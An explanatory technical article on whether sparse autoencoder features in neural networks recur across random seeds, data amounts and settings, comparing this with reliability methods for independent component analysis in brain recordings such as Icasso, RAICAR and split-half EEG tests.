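# Reproducibility of learned interpretability features across random seeds and datasets

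## Why two training runs can give different features

A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer outputs a long list of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. Many use dictionary learning, which rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few items from a large inventory that an algorithm has learned from millions of examples. The items are called features, and the inventory is called a dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one thing a person could name, such as Korean text or percent signs. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on the large network's activations.

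An SAE's training starts from random numbers, so two runs with different starting numbers learn partly different dictionaries, even from the same activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) reports a case in which only 30% of the features appeared in both runs. Brain researchers had already met this problem with independent component analysis (ICA), which separates overlapping signals in a recording. Himberg and Hyvärinen warned in *Icasso* (2003) that most ICA algorithms return different components from run to run, and that users cannot tell which ones to take seriously.

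Disagreement between training runs matters most to people who act on features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes using a good dictionary to monitor a network for a particular feature and to change the network's behaviour by altering a feature's value. An auditor who clears a model because some feature stayed inactive, or an engineer who steers it by turning a feature up, relies on a feature that the next training run may not learn.

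### Activations, features and dictionaries

Single neurons would be the obvious things to interpret, but many of them respond to unrelated inputs. Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, describe one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text alike. A possible explanation is superposition: the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. Picture the activations of a layer with 512 neurons as a point in a space of 512 dimensions. A combination of neurons is then a direction in that space, and the aim is to find a set of directions from which one can rebuild every point:

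x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₙ(x)dₙ

Here x is the activation vector, b a constant offset, dᵢ a direction of length one, and fᵢ(x) the strength of feature i on this input. Bricken and colleagues looked most closely at a dictionary of 4,096 features for their layer of 512 neurons, and they trained others with up to 131,072. Because there are many more directions than dimensions, infinitely many combinations of strengths could reconstruct the same x. The problem becomes solvable only if we also require sparsity, meaning that nearly all the strengths are zero on any one input.

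### The sparse autoencoder

Researchers collect training data by running text through the network, with its weights frozen, and storing one layer's activations in a buffer. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) draw small batches from the buffer, use each activation once, and refill the buffer from new text.

The SAE itself has two halves. An encoder computes the feature strengths z from x, and a decoder computes an approximation x̂ from z. In the older version, the ReLU SAE, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, take as their baseline, the formulas are

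z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Each row of the matrix E is the encoder vector of one feature, and the matching column of D is its decoder vector, the dᵢ of the earlier formula. The vectors b and c are constant offsets that training adjusts along with E and D. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The first term of the loss measures the reconstruction error. The second term adds up the feature strengths and multiplies the sum by a constant λ, so that training can lower the loss by switching features off. As a side effect, this penalty lowers the strengths of features that should be active.

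A TopK SAE has the same decoder but no penalty:

z = TopK(E(x − b) + c)

loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

TopK keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. The researcher therefore chooses the number of active features directly instead of tuning λ to reach it, and Gao and colleagues got better reconstructions this way at equal sparsity. The drawback is that TopK is discontinuous, so a tiny change in x can push one feature out of the top k and bring in another at full strength.

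Most other variants change the sparsity rule. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, so a complicated input can use more features than a simple one. JumpReLU sets any strength below a threshold to zero. Matryoshka SAEs divide the dictionary into nested groups and train the small groups to reconstruct the activations too.

### Independent component analysis

Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, introduce the method with two people talking in a room that has two microphones. Each microphone records both voices, in proportions that depend on the distances. In matrix form this is

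x = As

where x holds the recorded signals at one moment, s holds the original sources, and A holds the mixing proportions. The analyst knows only x. ICA adds the assumption that the sources are statistically independent, so that the value of one gives no information about the value of another. A sum of independent signals usually has a distribution closer to the Gaussian bell curve than its parts have. An ICA algorithm can therefore try different weightings of the recordings and look for those whose output is as far from Gaussian as possible; each such output is one source. (Two sources that are themselves Gaussian defeat the method.)

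The columns of A correspond to an SAE's decoder vectors and s to its feature strengths, and in both methods the algorithm has to find the vectors and strengths together. The standard ICA model has as many components as recorded signals, so A has an inverse W, and s = Wx gives each component as a fixed weighted sum of the recordings. But an SAE usually has many times more features than the activation vector has dimensions, so D has no inverse and the encoder can only estimate z.

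How much agreement to expect between runs depends on whether the method has a unique solution. The ICA model is identifiable if no more than one source is Gaussian, meaning that the data and the assumptions allow a single answer, apart from order and scale. For overcomplete dictionaries, which have more directions than dimensions, *PhysSAE* (2026) starts from the premise that infinitely many can reach the same reconstruction and sparsity. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, derive uniqueness for TopK SAEs, but under idealised conditions that include near-zero reconstruction error and a requirement on the data that nobody can check on a real network.

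### Order, scale and matching

The exception for order and scale applies to both methods. In ICA, one can double a source and halve its column of A, flip the sign of both, or reorder the sources and their columns together without changing x. In an SAE, reordering the rows of E and the columns of D in the same way makes the weights look different, but the network still computes the same function. A ReLU SAE would also allow rescaling, with longer decoder vectors compensating for smaller strengths. *Llama Scope* (2024), a collection of SAEs for the language model Llama 3.1, prevents this by resetting every decoder vector to length one after each batch, which is a common practice.

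Feature 17 of one dictionary thus has no particular relation to feature 17 of another, and any comparison has to begin by pairing features up. The usual yardstick is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, whatever their lengths. Song and colleagues take its absolute value, so opposite vectors count as the same direction. This suits ICA, where the sign is arbitrary, but in an SAE whose feature strengths can't be negative, opposite decoder vectors have different effects.

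Suppose two runs, A and B, give three features each, with these (invented) cosine similarities:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| **A2** | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| **A3** | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each feature from run A with the most similar feature from run B. A1 and A2 both match B1, A3 matches B3, and the mean similarity is 0.78. B2 has no match. The pairs change when the matching starts from run B, with B1 and B2 both matching A1.

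Greedy matching takes the highest number in the table, removes its row and column, and repeats. It pairs A1 with B1 at 0.90, then A3 with B3 at 0.60, which leaves A2 with B2 at 0.30. The mean falls to 0.60.

Optimal matching picks the complete one-to-one pairing with the highest total. In this example, it gives up the best single pair and matches A1 with B2 (0.80), A2 with B1 (0.85) and A3 with B3 (0.60), for a mean of 0.75. This task is known as the linear assignment problem, and the scientific software library SciPy includes a routine for it. Three features allow only six pairings, but the number grows factorially, so researchers use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best pairing without trying them all. Its running time still grows with the cube of the dictionary size, and Song and colleagues needed a few hours to match 65,536 features.

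If a feature counts as shared when its similarity to its partner is at least 0.7, a common threshold, the greedy method finds one shared feature in the table and the other two methods find two. The choice of method seems to matter less in real dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose got essentially the same shared fraction from nearest-neighbour and optimal matching. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) also compared these two methods in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, and the sets of matched features overlapped by 0.978, where 1 means the sets are identical.

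The rule for accepting a pair can matter far more. Ghosh and colleagues compared an SAE trained on 5 million activations with a reference trained on 500 million, matching encoder vectors and decoder vectors separately. For 67% of the features, both matchings gave the same partner in the reference. Only 2% also had a cosine similarity above 0.7 in both matchings. Either figure could be reported as the agreement between the two dictionaries.

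### What can differ between two runs

The most familiar source of variation is the random starting weights. An SAE's loss is non-convex, with many separate minima, and the one that training reaches tends to depend on where it began. Paulo and Belrose isolated this effect by changing only the starting weights and giving every run the same data in the same order. They attribute the variation to the many minima and suspect that the discontinuity of TopK increases it.

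Two training runs can give different features because the algorithm may get stuck at a solution clearly worse than the best one, or because several solutions may be equally good. Himberg and Hyvärinen made this distinction for ICA. A better optimiser would fix only the first problem. Gerasimov and colleagues lean towards the second explanation for many unstable SAE features. For example, a concept that fills a plane needs two directions to describe it, and many pairs of directions describe the same plane.

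Features can also differ because of the sample, since even a perfect optimiser would give slightly different answers on different finite samples from one source. Himberg and Hyvärinen therefore offer two kinds of rerun. One changes the starting point and keeps the data fixed, while the other keeps the starting point fixed and uses a bootstrapped data set, drawn at random, with repeats, from the original recording. *Identifying reliable independent components via split-half comparisons* (2009) lists too little data and stopping training too early as causes of unreliable components in brain recordings.

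The amount of training data has a large effect on which features an SAE learns. For a BatchTopK SAE on Google's Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that strictly matched the 500-million-activation reference rose from 2% at 5 million activations to 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. For a ReLU SAE, it rose from 28% to 47%. Reconstruction was close to the reference well before 50 million activations, so a good reconstruction score doesn't show that the features have settled. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print as examples, the feature has the same number in both dictionaries, which would be unlikely among thousands of features unless the runs shared their starting weights. If they did, the percentages measure the effect of data alone, and runs with different seeds would probably agree less.

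Training on more data does not always make features reproducible. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a dictionary trained on a random fraction of the data approaches the full-data dictionary as the sample grows, but they have to assume that training gets close to the best solution and that all best solutions contain the same features. If several dictionaries with different features are equally good, more data will not determine which one a run finds.

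Training runs can also differ in the kind of data they use, not just the amount. Ghosh and colleagues tried sampling activations at random and also picking those farthest from the ones already picked. At 5 million activations, the second method raised the average length of the training vectors by 29%, so the SAE was in effect learning from a different population. Practitioners also choose data to suit a task. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) trained its SAE first on text like the language model's pretraining data, then on conversations in chat format, because the SAE would be used to monitor a chatbot.

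Training runs can also differ in their settings, most obviously dictionary size. A larger dictionary often has several narrow features where a smaller one has a single broad feature, an effect called feature splitting. Splitting is not always severe. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025), a study of networks that process chemical structures, found that in early layers, more than 80% of a small dictionary's features had a counterpart in a larger one at a cosine similarity above 0.9. But it also reports weaker one-to-one correspondence, which it tentatively attributes to splitting.

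Finally, the network under study also starts from a random initialization. *PhysSAE* studies networks trained to solve physics equations. It separates the effect of the network's seed from that of the SAE's seed by training each network from several seeds, then training three SAEs on each trained network. Its measure of where causal effects are concentrated was stable across network seeds, even though individual features did not recur across SAE seeds.

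Published comparisons do not always separate these sources. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that its training runs were robust to the random seed, but the seed set both the starting weights and the sample of text, so if the runs had disagreed, nobody could have told which was responsible. Comparisons can also mislead when every run uses the same seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from researchers at Google DeepMind that every SAE in the public Gemma Scope collection began from the same seed, and they suspect that this partly explains another team's success in matching features between layers of that collection.

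### Reproducible and true

Even if all the runs agree, their features may not be the ones the network uses. Checking this directly requires a list of the true features, which exists only for artificial data. The synthetic model in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) generates activations from 16,384 known directions. Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov ran a separate synthetic test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) and found that three of four SAE types recovered only 7–9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance in the data.

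Errors can also be systematic, in which case repeated runs would agree on them. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built a toy data set from five known features, with two active at a time on average, and made one feature tend to occur with each of the others. They initialized an SAE with the true features and trained it with a sparsity setting slightly too low, 1.8 active features instead of 2. During training, the other four learned features each absorbed part of the co-occurring one. In a larger toy model with 11 features active on average and a setting of 5, the trained SAE had a reconstruction error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that below the correct setting the true dictionary is not a local minimum of the loss, so training would move away from it whatever the seed. Since the correlations in the data determine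 how the features mix, runs with different seeds may well produce much the same wrong features.

A repeatable component can also be real and still not be what the researcher was looking for. Some of the most repeatable components that Himberg and Hyvärinen found in a magnetic recording of the brain came from eye movements, the heartbeat and a digital watch.

Low agreement between runs does not show that the learned features are false. Song and colleagues gave SAEs room for 160 features on synthetic data that had only 80. The learned dictionaries matched the true features with a mean similarity of 0.95, but matched each other at only 0.77. Because the SAEs had room for twice as many features as the data contained, several learned features could match one true feature well, and different runs learned different ones.

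## Icasso: repeated runs and clustering of brain-signal components

Icasso assesses which ICA components are reliable. It runs ICA many times, groups similar components, and scores each group by how similar its members are to one another and how different they are from components outside the group. Himberg and Hyvärinen released it in 2003 as a free MATLAB package. *Validating the independent components of neuroimaging time series via clustering and visualization* (Himberg, Hyvärinen and Esposito, 2004) then presented it to brain-imaging researchers.

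The overall score of an ICA run describes its whole set of components and, as Himberg and Hyvärinen point out, gives no information about the reliability of each one. Running ICA many times and keeping only the run with the best score would be simpler than clustering the components from all runs, but it would not show which components are reliable.

### From many runs to a few clusters

The analyst first chooses the settings of FastICA, the ICA algorithm that Icasso uses, and keeps them the same in every run. The settings include the number of components to extract, the formula that measures how far a signal is from Gaussian, and whether to extract the components together or one at a time.

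Icasso runs FastICA M times, with new starting points, bootstrapped data or both. New starting points test whether the algorithm finds a component again in the same data, while bootstrapping shows how much the component depends on which moments the recording includes. Changing both is a stricter test, but it doesn't show which change caused a poor result.

Bootstrapping is a fairly mild test, though. A bootstrapped data set contains about 63% of the original time points, many of them more than once, so any two bootstrapped sets share many time points. The split-half test in *Identifying reliable independent components via split-half comparisons* avoids this overlap by using separate halves of the recording.

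If each run gives n components, there are M × n estimates to compare. Icasso computes the correlation between the signals of every pair and drops the sign:

σᵢⱼ = |rᵢⱼ|

Correlation is the cosine similarity of two signals after subtracting each signal's mean, so σ is 1 when two components rise and fall in exact proportion. In a recording over time, σ compares when the components are active, not where in the brain they come from. *Extracting reproducible subject specific MEG evoked responses with independent component analysis* criticises Icasso and similar methods because they typically check either the timing or the spatial pattern, but not both.

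Icasso then clusters the estimates by average linkage. Each estimate starts as its own cluster. Icasso repeatedly merges the two clusters whose members are most similar to each other on average, until it reaches the number of clusters, L, that the analyst has set. Himberg and Hyvärinen also considered measuring the similarity of two clusters by their closest pair of members, which is reportedly more sensitive to noise, or by their most distant pair, which led to inconsistent merging in their trials.

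Finally, the analyst inspects the clusters in a ranked list and on a two-dimensional map, where each estimate is a point and an ideal cluster appears as a single point. Icasso represents each cluster by its centrotype, the estimate with the greatest total similarity to the other members. Unlike an average, the centrotype is an actual result from one of the runs. But the centrotypes of different clusters may come from different runs, so the final set can lack mathematical properties of a single ICA solution. Aalto University's *Icasso documentation* warns that the components may no longer be exactly orthogonal, and that users have to correct this themselves if later calculations require orthogonality.

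Comparing every pair of estimates takes much more computation as the number of estimates grows. The documentation suggests 50 runs of 15 components, or 750 estimates, and puts the practical limit at 1,000 to 2,000. A single SAE dictionary is often larger than that, so researchers who pool several dictionaries need a way to group the features that takes less computation.

### The cluster quality index

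Icasso ranks the clusters by the cluster quality index (Iq). For a cluster C with n members and N estimates outside it, the formula is

Iq(C) = (1/n²) Σ σᵢⱼ [i and j in C] − (1/(nN)) Σ σᵢⱼ [i in C, j outside C]

The first term is the average similarity inside the cluster, and the second is the average similarity between its members and the estimates outside it. An ideal cluster, whose members are identical and uncorrelated with all other estimates, has an Iq of 1.

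Suppose a cluster has three estimates with pairwise similarities of 0.9, and their similarity to every outside estimate is 0.1. The first sum includes each estimate's similarity to itself, which gives three entries of 1, and counts each pair twice, which gives six entries of 0.9. The average is (3 + 5.4)/9 ≈ 0.93, and subtracting 0.1 gives an Iq of about 0.83.

Suppose a component appeared in only one run and has the same outside similarity of 0.1. The only entry in its first sum is its similarity to itself, which is 1, so its Iq is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The formula therefore ranks it above a component that appeared three times with close agreement.

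The package blocks this extreme case: according to the function list by Himberg and Hyvärinen, it returns no index for a cluster with one member. Small clusters still have an advantage, however. If every pair in a cluster has similarity r, the inside average is

(1 + (n − 1)r)/n

With r = 0.5, the formula gives 0.75 for two estimates but 0.53 for fifteen. It also doesn't account for runs missing from the cluster, so ten identical estimates have the same inside average whether the analyst ran ICA 10 or 100 times.

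Reports of Iq should therefore include the cluster size and the total number of runs. Even the size can mislead, because Icasso allows one cluster to contain several components from the same run (Pendse, Borsook and Becerra, 2011, *A Simple and Objective Method for Reproducible Resting State Network (RSN) Detection*). The number of different runs represented in the cluster would be a better measure.

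Iq also penalizes near-duplicates only slightly. In a set of 20 equal-sized clusters, a cluster with a similarity of 0.8 to its nearest neighbour and 0.05 to the other 18 has an average outside similarity of 0.09. If the neighbour were as unrelated as the rest, the average would be 0.05, so the near-duplicate lowers Iq by only 0.04. If an algorithm splits one source into two similar components in every run, both components can therefore get high scores.

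### A test on a magnetic recording of the brain

Himberg and Hyvärinen tested Icasso on magnetoencephalography (MEG) data, which measure the weak magnetic fields around the head. The recording had 122 channels, lasted about two minutes and contained 17,730 time points. To limit noise and overfitting, they first reduced the data from 122 dimensions to 20 with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance. They then ran FastICA 15 times from random starting points and grouped the resulting 300 component estimates into 20 clusters.

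Signals from outside the brain ranked near the top. Eye movements accounted for the first and second clusters, the heartbeat for the third, the muscles used in biting for the fifth and sixth, and the digital watch for the seventh. When Himberg and Hyvärinen repeated the whole procedure, the same four clusters always took the first four places. The biting components were less reliable, especially when they used a different measure of non-Gaussianity.

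The fourth cluster and clusters 8 to 11 had no known explanation. The fourth stayed reliable in the repeated experiments, including those that combined new starting points with bootstrapping, so neither chance in the algorithm nor the choice of time points is a likely cause. Himberg and Hyvärinen, in their later paper with Esposito, recommend investigating what physical or technical process lies behind such components.

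The artifacts from the eyes, the heart and the watch are good evidence that repeatable components can correspond to real sources, because those sources were known to exist. However, these artifacts are strong signals, which any method should find easily. They provide less evidence about weak signals from the brain itself, for which nobody knew the correct components.

### Choosing the number of clusters

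If L is too small, unrelated components end up in the same cluster. If L is too large, one component can spread over several clusters, and these fragments may still score well because the formula gives small clusters an advantage.

Formulas for picking a natural number of clusters disagreed badly on the MEG data. The R-index, which the package displays, had its best value at 9 clusters and another local optimum at 13. One variant of an older measure, Dunn's index, gave 12 clusters and another gave 21, while two other variants gave 2 in every experiment. Himberg and Hyvärinen concluded that the user should choose the number, starting from the dimension of the data (here 20) and exploring other values.

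The choice of L, the number of clusters, hardly affected the strongest components. Reducing L from 20 to 13 left the top 11 clusters unchanged and merged the other nine into two. Clusters that appear across a range of L are safer to rely on than those that appear at only one value. A researcher can check this without reclustering, because the same clustering tree gives the clusters for every L.

### Aligning components across runs

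RAICAR, short for "ranking and averaging independent component analysis by reproducibility", removes the need to choose L. Its inventors presented it at a conference in 2007 and published the full method in 2008. They designed it for functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow through the brain. ICA usually splits fMRI data into spatial maps, each with its own time course.

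In *Ranking and Averaging Independent Component Analysis by Reproducibility (RAICAR)*, Yang, LaConte and colleagues take K runs of C components each and correlate all the component maps. RAICAR starts a group with the two maps from different runs that have the highest correlation. In every other run, it finds the best match to each of these two maps. The two matches are usually the same map; if not, RAICAR adds the one with the higher correlation to the group. It then sets the group aside and repeats the process with the remaining maps until it has C groups.

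RAICAR extends greedy matching to many runs. Each group contains exactly one map from each run, whereas an Icasso cluster can contain several from the same run. But the last groups are made up of leftover maps, so a group's existence is not evidence of reproducibility. RAICAR ranks the groups by the sum of the pairwise correlations within each one, ignoring those below a threshold. It averages the maps in a group to produce the final component.

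With K runs there are K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is also the highest possible RAICAR score. Yang and colleagues use half of this maximum as their cut-off for an important component. For 30 runs, the maximum is 435 and the cut-off is 217.5. A component that returns perfectly in 15 of the 30 runs and has no match above the threshold in the rest scores 105. It would have to return in at least 22 runs, which gives 231, to pass. Missing runs therefore lower a component's RAICAR score sharply, whereas 15 identical estimates in Icasso would form a perfectly tight cluster.

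Yang and colleagues tested RAICAR on simulated scans with six sources, a varying background and noise. RAICAR estimated the number of sources correctly for recordings of different lengths, while the estimates from Icasso and MELODIC, another common package, varied with length. The results of ten RAICAR repetitions differed little from each other and were more accurate than those of most single ICA runs.

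The thresholds still depend on judgement, though. Yang and colleagues base the threshold for individual correlations on a dip in their distribution, but *The human vestibular cortex*, a study of the brain areas for balance, used a default of 0.5 with 30 runs. Pendse and colleagues object that RAICAR users choose the final cut-off by eye or set it to an arbitrary value, and propose a significance test instead.

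### Comparing ICA algorithms on fMRI

How often components recur also depends on the algorithm. In *Comparing the reliability of different ICA algorithms for fMRI analysis*, Wei, Bao and Fan (2022) applied Icasso to four ICA algorithms that start from random numbers. They used one scan of a patient receiving electrical nerve stimulation and one of a healthy man moving his foot or imagining the movement. They ran Icasso ten times for each algorithm and scan, with 10, 20 and so on up to 100 ICA runs.

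The stimulation scan had 12 components, so the ten Icasso results contained 120 clusters for each algorithm. The table gives the highest median Iq among those results, the number of clusters whose size differed from the number of runs, and the typical agreement with the maps from Infomax, a widely used algorithm.

| Algorithm | Highest median Iq | Clusters of the wrong size (of 120) | Median correlation with Infomax |
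|---|---|---|---|
| Infomax | 0.984 | 0 | – |
| FastICA | 0.952 | 21 | 0.997 |
| EVD | 0.967 | 2 | 0.518 |
| COMBI | 0.919 | 48 | 0.991 |

COMBI's results show why cluster size matters. Its median Iq was 0.919, but 48 of its clusters were the wrong size. Four of its ten results contained clusters with a single estimate, for which Icasso returns no Iq. Wei and colleagues left out all four when they looked for the highest median, so the worst results could not lower the score.

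EVD's components were consistent from run to run but differed from those Infomax found. Wei and colleagues also compared five deterministic algorithms, which give the same answer every time and so would pass any test based on new starting points. On this scan, these algorithms' median correlations with Infomax ranged from 0.66 to 0.96. Agreement between runs of one algorithm can therefore reflect the algorithm's biases as much as the data.

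Even the consensus from Icasso did not always repeat. For FastICA on the stimulation scan, Wei and colleagues matched the components of the best Icasso result with those of the other nine results. Five matches had a correlation below 0.9, and the lowest was 0.005. On the movement scan, every match had a correlation above 0.99 for all four algorithms.

Wei and colleagues conclude that Infomax is the most reliable of the nine algorithms and that 10 runs are enough for it. The cluster sizes support the first conclusion for these two scans, although Infomax and FastICA did not differ significantly in Iq. The comparison with the deterministic algorithms is weaker evidence because Infomax served as the reference. Wei and colleagues found no significant differences between 10 and 100 runs, but with only 8 to 12 components per result, their test could easily miss a moderate difference. In *Consistency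 of Independent Component Analysis for FMRI*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2021) recommend more than 50 runs.

### Changing the number of components

All these tests keep the number of components fixed. In principal component analysis, adding a component leaves the earlier ones unchanged, but in ICA it may change them all. *Icasso algorithm*, stabilized-ica's guide to its Python version of Icasso, warns that too few components can fuse separate sources and too many can split one source into noisy parts. It recommends running Icasso with a range of component numbers, plotting the ranked Iq values for each, and looking for the point where the number of unstable components starts to rise. This approach comes from work on gene expression, and according to the guide, other data may not show such a clear turning point.

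Zhao and colleagues separately tested whether components persisted when the number extracted changed. They scanned 58 people, 40 of them with type 2 diabetes, and ran ICA 50 times for each number of components. They clustered the components using the maps and time courses together. The average Iq stayed above 0.8 when they extracted fewer than 30 components, and they chose 21 as the best number.

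Zhao and colleagues then looked for each of the 21 components in the results for smaller and larger numbers of components. Their consistency score is the average quality of the matches minus a penalty. For smaller numbers, the penalty applies when a component disappears after first appearing, and for larger numbers, it applies when the match quality fluctuates. They computed the score once from correlations, with a cut-off of 0.8, and once from Iq, with a cut-off of 0.9. Only 8 of the 21 components passed both. A good Iq at one setting is thus weak evidence that a component will be found consistently when the number of components changes.

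The usual formulas for choosing the number of components were of little help. Three of them gave 11, 9 and 2 for the same data, and Zhao and colleagues found that the components at those numbers were mostly inconsistent. Wei and colleagues used the formula that gave 2, the minimum description length criterion, to choose 12 and 8 components for their scans.

A component that fails the consistency test can still contain real signal. Zhao and colleagues expected the inconsistent components to be noise, but some mixed noise with a real brain network. Conversely, structured noise can persist at every setting. In simulated data with five true sources, some noise components from Infomax had fairly consistent maps and time courses, although their Iq was lower.

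### Cut-offs in published studies

Researchers have no agreed Iq cut-off for accepting components. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Frequency-Dependent Brain Networks from Ongoing EEG Using Spatial ICA*, recorded electrical signals from the scalps of 14 people listening to a tango. They ran ICA 100 times per person and called the result stable if Iq was above 0.7, though they acknowledged that this criterion was not an established one. Most components passed, and they seem to have kept all 280 for the next stage, so the cut-off served as a general check on the analysis rather than a filter.

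Smart, Yttredahl and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven analysis of kappa opioid receptor binding in major depressive disorder*, cite 0.8 as the Iq cut-off in earlier brain-scanning work. They extracted three components from scans of 23 people, and all three had an Iq above 0.95 after 20 runs.

The same cut-off can be strict in one study and lenient in another. If the average similarity to outside estimates is 0.1, a cluster of identical estimates scores only 0.9. If it is 0.02, a cluster with an average inside similarity of 0.92 also scores 0.9. High similarities also arise by chance far more easily when the analyst extracts three components than when there are 20, because two random directions have an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.5 in three dimensions but only about 0.18 in 20.

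## Split-half checks on EEG components

Groppe, Makeig and Kutas wanted a reliability test that needs few ICA runs and has a statistically meaningful cut-off. Their method, published in *Identifying reliable independent components via split-half comparisons*, runs ICA on a whole recording and on each half, then keeps the components that appear all three times. They tested it on electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages with electrodes on the scalp.

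The number of runs mattered because the analysis used extended Infomax, a slow algorithm that some evidence favours over faster ones. Even 100 runs per person could take too long on the computers many laboratories had in 2009, and the textbook advice for some bootstrap calculations is 1,000 runs.

Groppe and colleagues also expect repeated runs on the same data to overestimate reliability. In their runs, a formula computed the starting weights from the data, so disagreement between the halves probably comes more from the data than from the seed.

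### The five steps

1. Run ICA on the full recording.
2. Split the recording into two comparable halves.
3. Run ICA on each half.
4. Match each component from the full recording with one component from each half, which gives a triplet.
5. Accept the component from the full recording as reliable if all three members of the triplet are significantly similar to one another.

Groppe and colleagues put the odd trials of each experimental condition in one half and the even trials in the other. Cutting the recording in the middle would have made the halves less comparable, because people tire during an experiment: they blink more, relax their muscles and make more mistakes. Both interleaved halves still come from the same session and electrode placement, so agreement between them doesn't show that a component would be found again on another day.

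### Scalp pattern and activity

An EEG component has a scalp pattern (its column of A), which shows how strongly it contributes to each electrode, and an activity over time, computed using its row of W. One can agree between runs when the other does not, as with the decoder and encoder vectors of an SAE feature.

Groppe and colleagues applied Icasso to one person's 64-channel recording to show that a component's scalp pattern and activity both need checking. They ran FastICA on 100 bootstrapped data sets and grouped the 6,400 resulting components into 53 clusters by their activity. In one cluster, which captured blinks and eye-muscle activity, the scalp patterns agreed closely but the activities did not. In another, which consisted largely of noise at a single electrode, the activities agreed fairly well but the scalp patterns varied. Researchers use the scalp pattern to estimate where in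 the brain a signal comes from, so they could get the location wrong if a component has a repeatable activity but an unstable pattern.

The distance between two scalp patterns is one minus their absolute cosine similarity:

d_pattern = 1 − |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|

For the activities, Groppe and colleagues first multiply each one by the length of its scalp pattern, which cancels the arbitrary scale, and flip one activity if the patterns have opposite signs. With v for the adjusted activities, the distance is

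d_activity = Σ(vᵢ − vⱼ)² / min(Σvᵢ², Σvⱼ²)

where the sums run over all time points. Identical activities have a distance of 0, and uncorrelated activities of equal strength have an expected distance of 2. Dividing by the weaker activity matters because dividing by the stronger one would put a strong component at a distance of only about 1 from almost any weak one. The two halves contain different trials, so the comparison also requires applying both sets of weights to the same recording.

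### Why greedy matching

Groppe and colleagues match components using only their scalp patterns, which have 64 numbers each instead of many thousands. They prefer greedy to optimal matching because they expect some components to have no true counterpart in the other run. Optimal matching minimises the total distance, and they found that this tends to split up very similar pairs to avoid very dissimilar ones.

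Suppose the first run yields components P and Q, and the second yields P′ and R. P′ is P recovered with a similarity of 0.95, while Q does not return and R is unrelated to either original component. P has a similarity of 0.70 to R, and Q has a similarity of 0.60 to P′ and 0.10 to R. Greedy matching pairs P with P′ and leaves Q with R, for a total of 1.05. Optimal matching pairs P with R and Q with P′, for a total of 1.30. A cut-off of 0.75 keeps the correct pair, P and P′, from greedy matching but rejects both pairs from optimal matching.

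### Setting the threshold

Setting a similarity threshold requires a null, the similarity expected between unrelated components. Groppe and colleagues first tried a permutation test, which shuffles the 64 weights of each scalp pattern thousands of times and checks whether the real pair is more similar than the shuffled ones. They applied it to pairs of components from a single ICA run, none of which should match. For 6% of the 2,016 pairs, the real similarity exceeded that of all 4,000 permutations. In a correct test, this would happen for about one pair in 4,001, so the false-positive rate was more than 200 times too high.

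Shuffling the weights across electrodes makes the null far too easy to beat, probably because it destroys the smoothness of real scalp patterns. These patterns are smooth because neighbouring electrodes pick up similar voltages, and two unrelated smooth patterns resemble each other more than two shuffled ones do.

Groppe and colleagues then built the null distribution from real components. For each participant, they compared each half of the recording with the full recording and the two halves with each other, measuring the distance from every component of one run to every component of the other. With 64 components per run and 16 participants, these three comparisons gave 196,608 pairs. At most 64 of the 4,096 pairs in each comparison can be true matches, so nearly all the distances are between different components, and the few true matches make the test slightly stricter.

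They set the threshold to accept the closest 1/n of all pairs, where n is the number of components, because this leaves room for every component to have exactly one partner. In the 64-channel data, a pair passed if it met either of these conditions:

| | Scalp-pattern distance below | Activity distance below |
|---|---|---|
| **Similar patterns** | 0.28 | 1.96 |
| **Very similar patterns** | 0.13 | 2.22 |

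The limits on activity are loose. Two equally strong activities need a correlation of only 0.02 to get below 1.96. If the scalp patterns have a cosine similarity above 0.87, even uncorrelated activities of equal strength can pass.

The nominal false-positive rate is 1/n, but the real rate for a pair is higher because the matching step has already picked partners with similar scalp patterns, whereas the null contains every possible pair. Groppe and colleagues acknowledge that this bias makes the true rate impossible to know. They defend the test by pointing out that the activities must also agree and that the matching does not use them. This defence is only partly convincing because the limits on activity are loose, though requiring all three pairs in a triplet to pass makes false positives less likely.

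The threshold could also be too lenient for poor data. It always accepts the closest 1/n of the pairs, so it could accept unrelated components when there are too few true matches. Groppe and colleagues recognised this risk and checked whether the test would still accept many components when ICA had too little data.

### How many components passed

The 16 participants watched a screen and silently counted rare targets among common stimuli. After bad trials were removed, the recordings averaged 643 one-second trials each. For the participant whose results Groppe and colleagues show in full, 33 of the 64 components were reliable. Most of these were strong and had plausible scalp patterns, and only one of the 16 weakest components was reliable.

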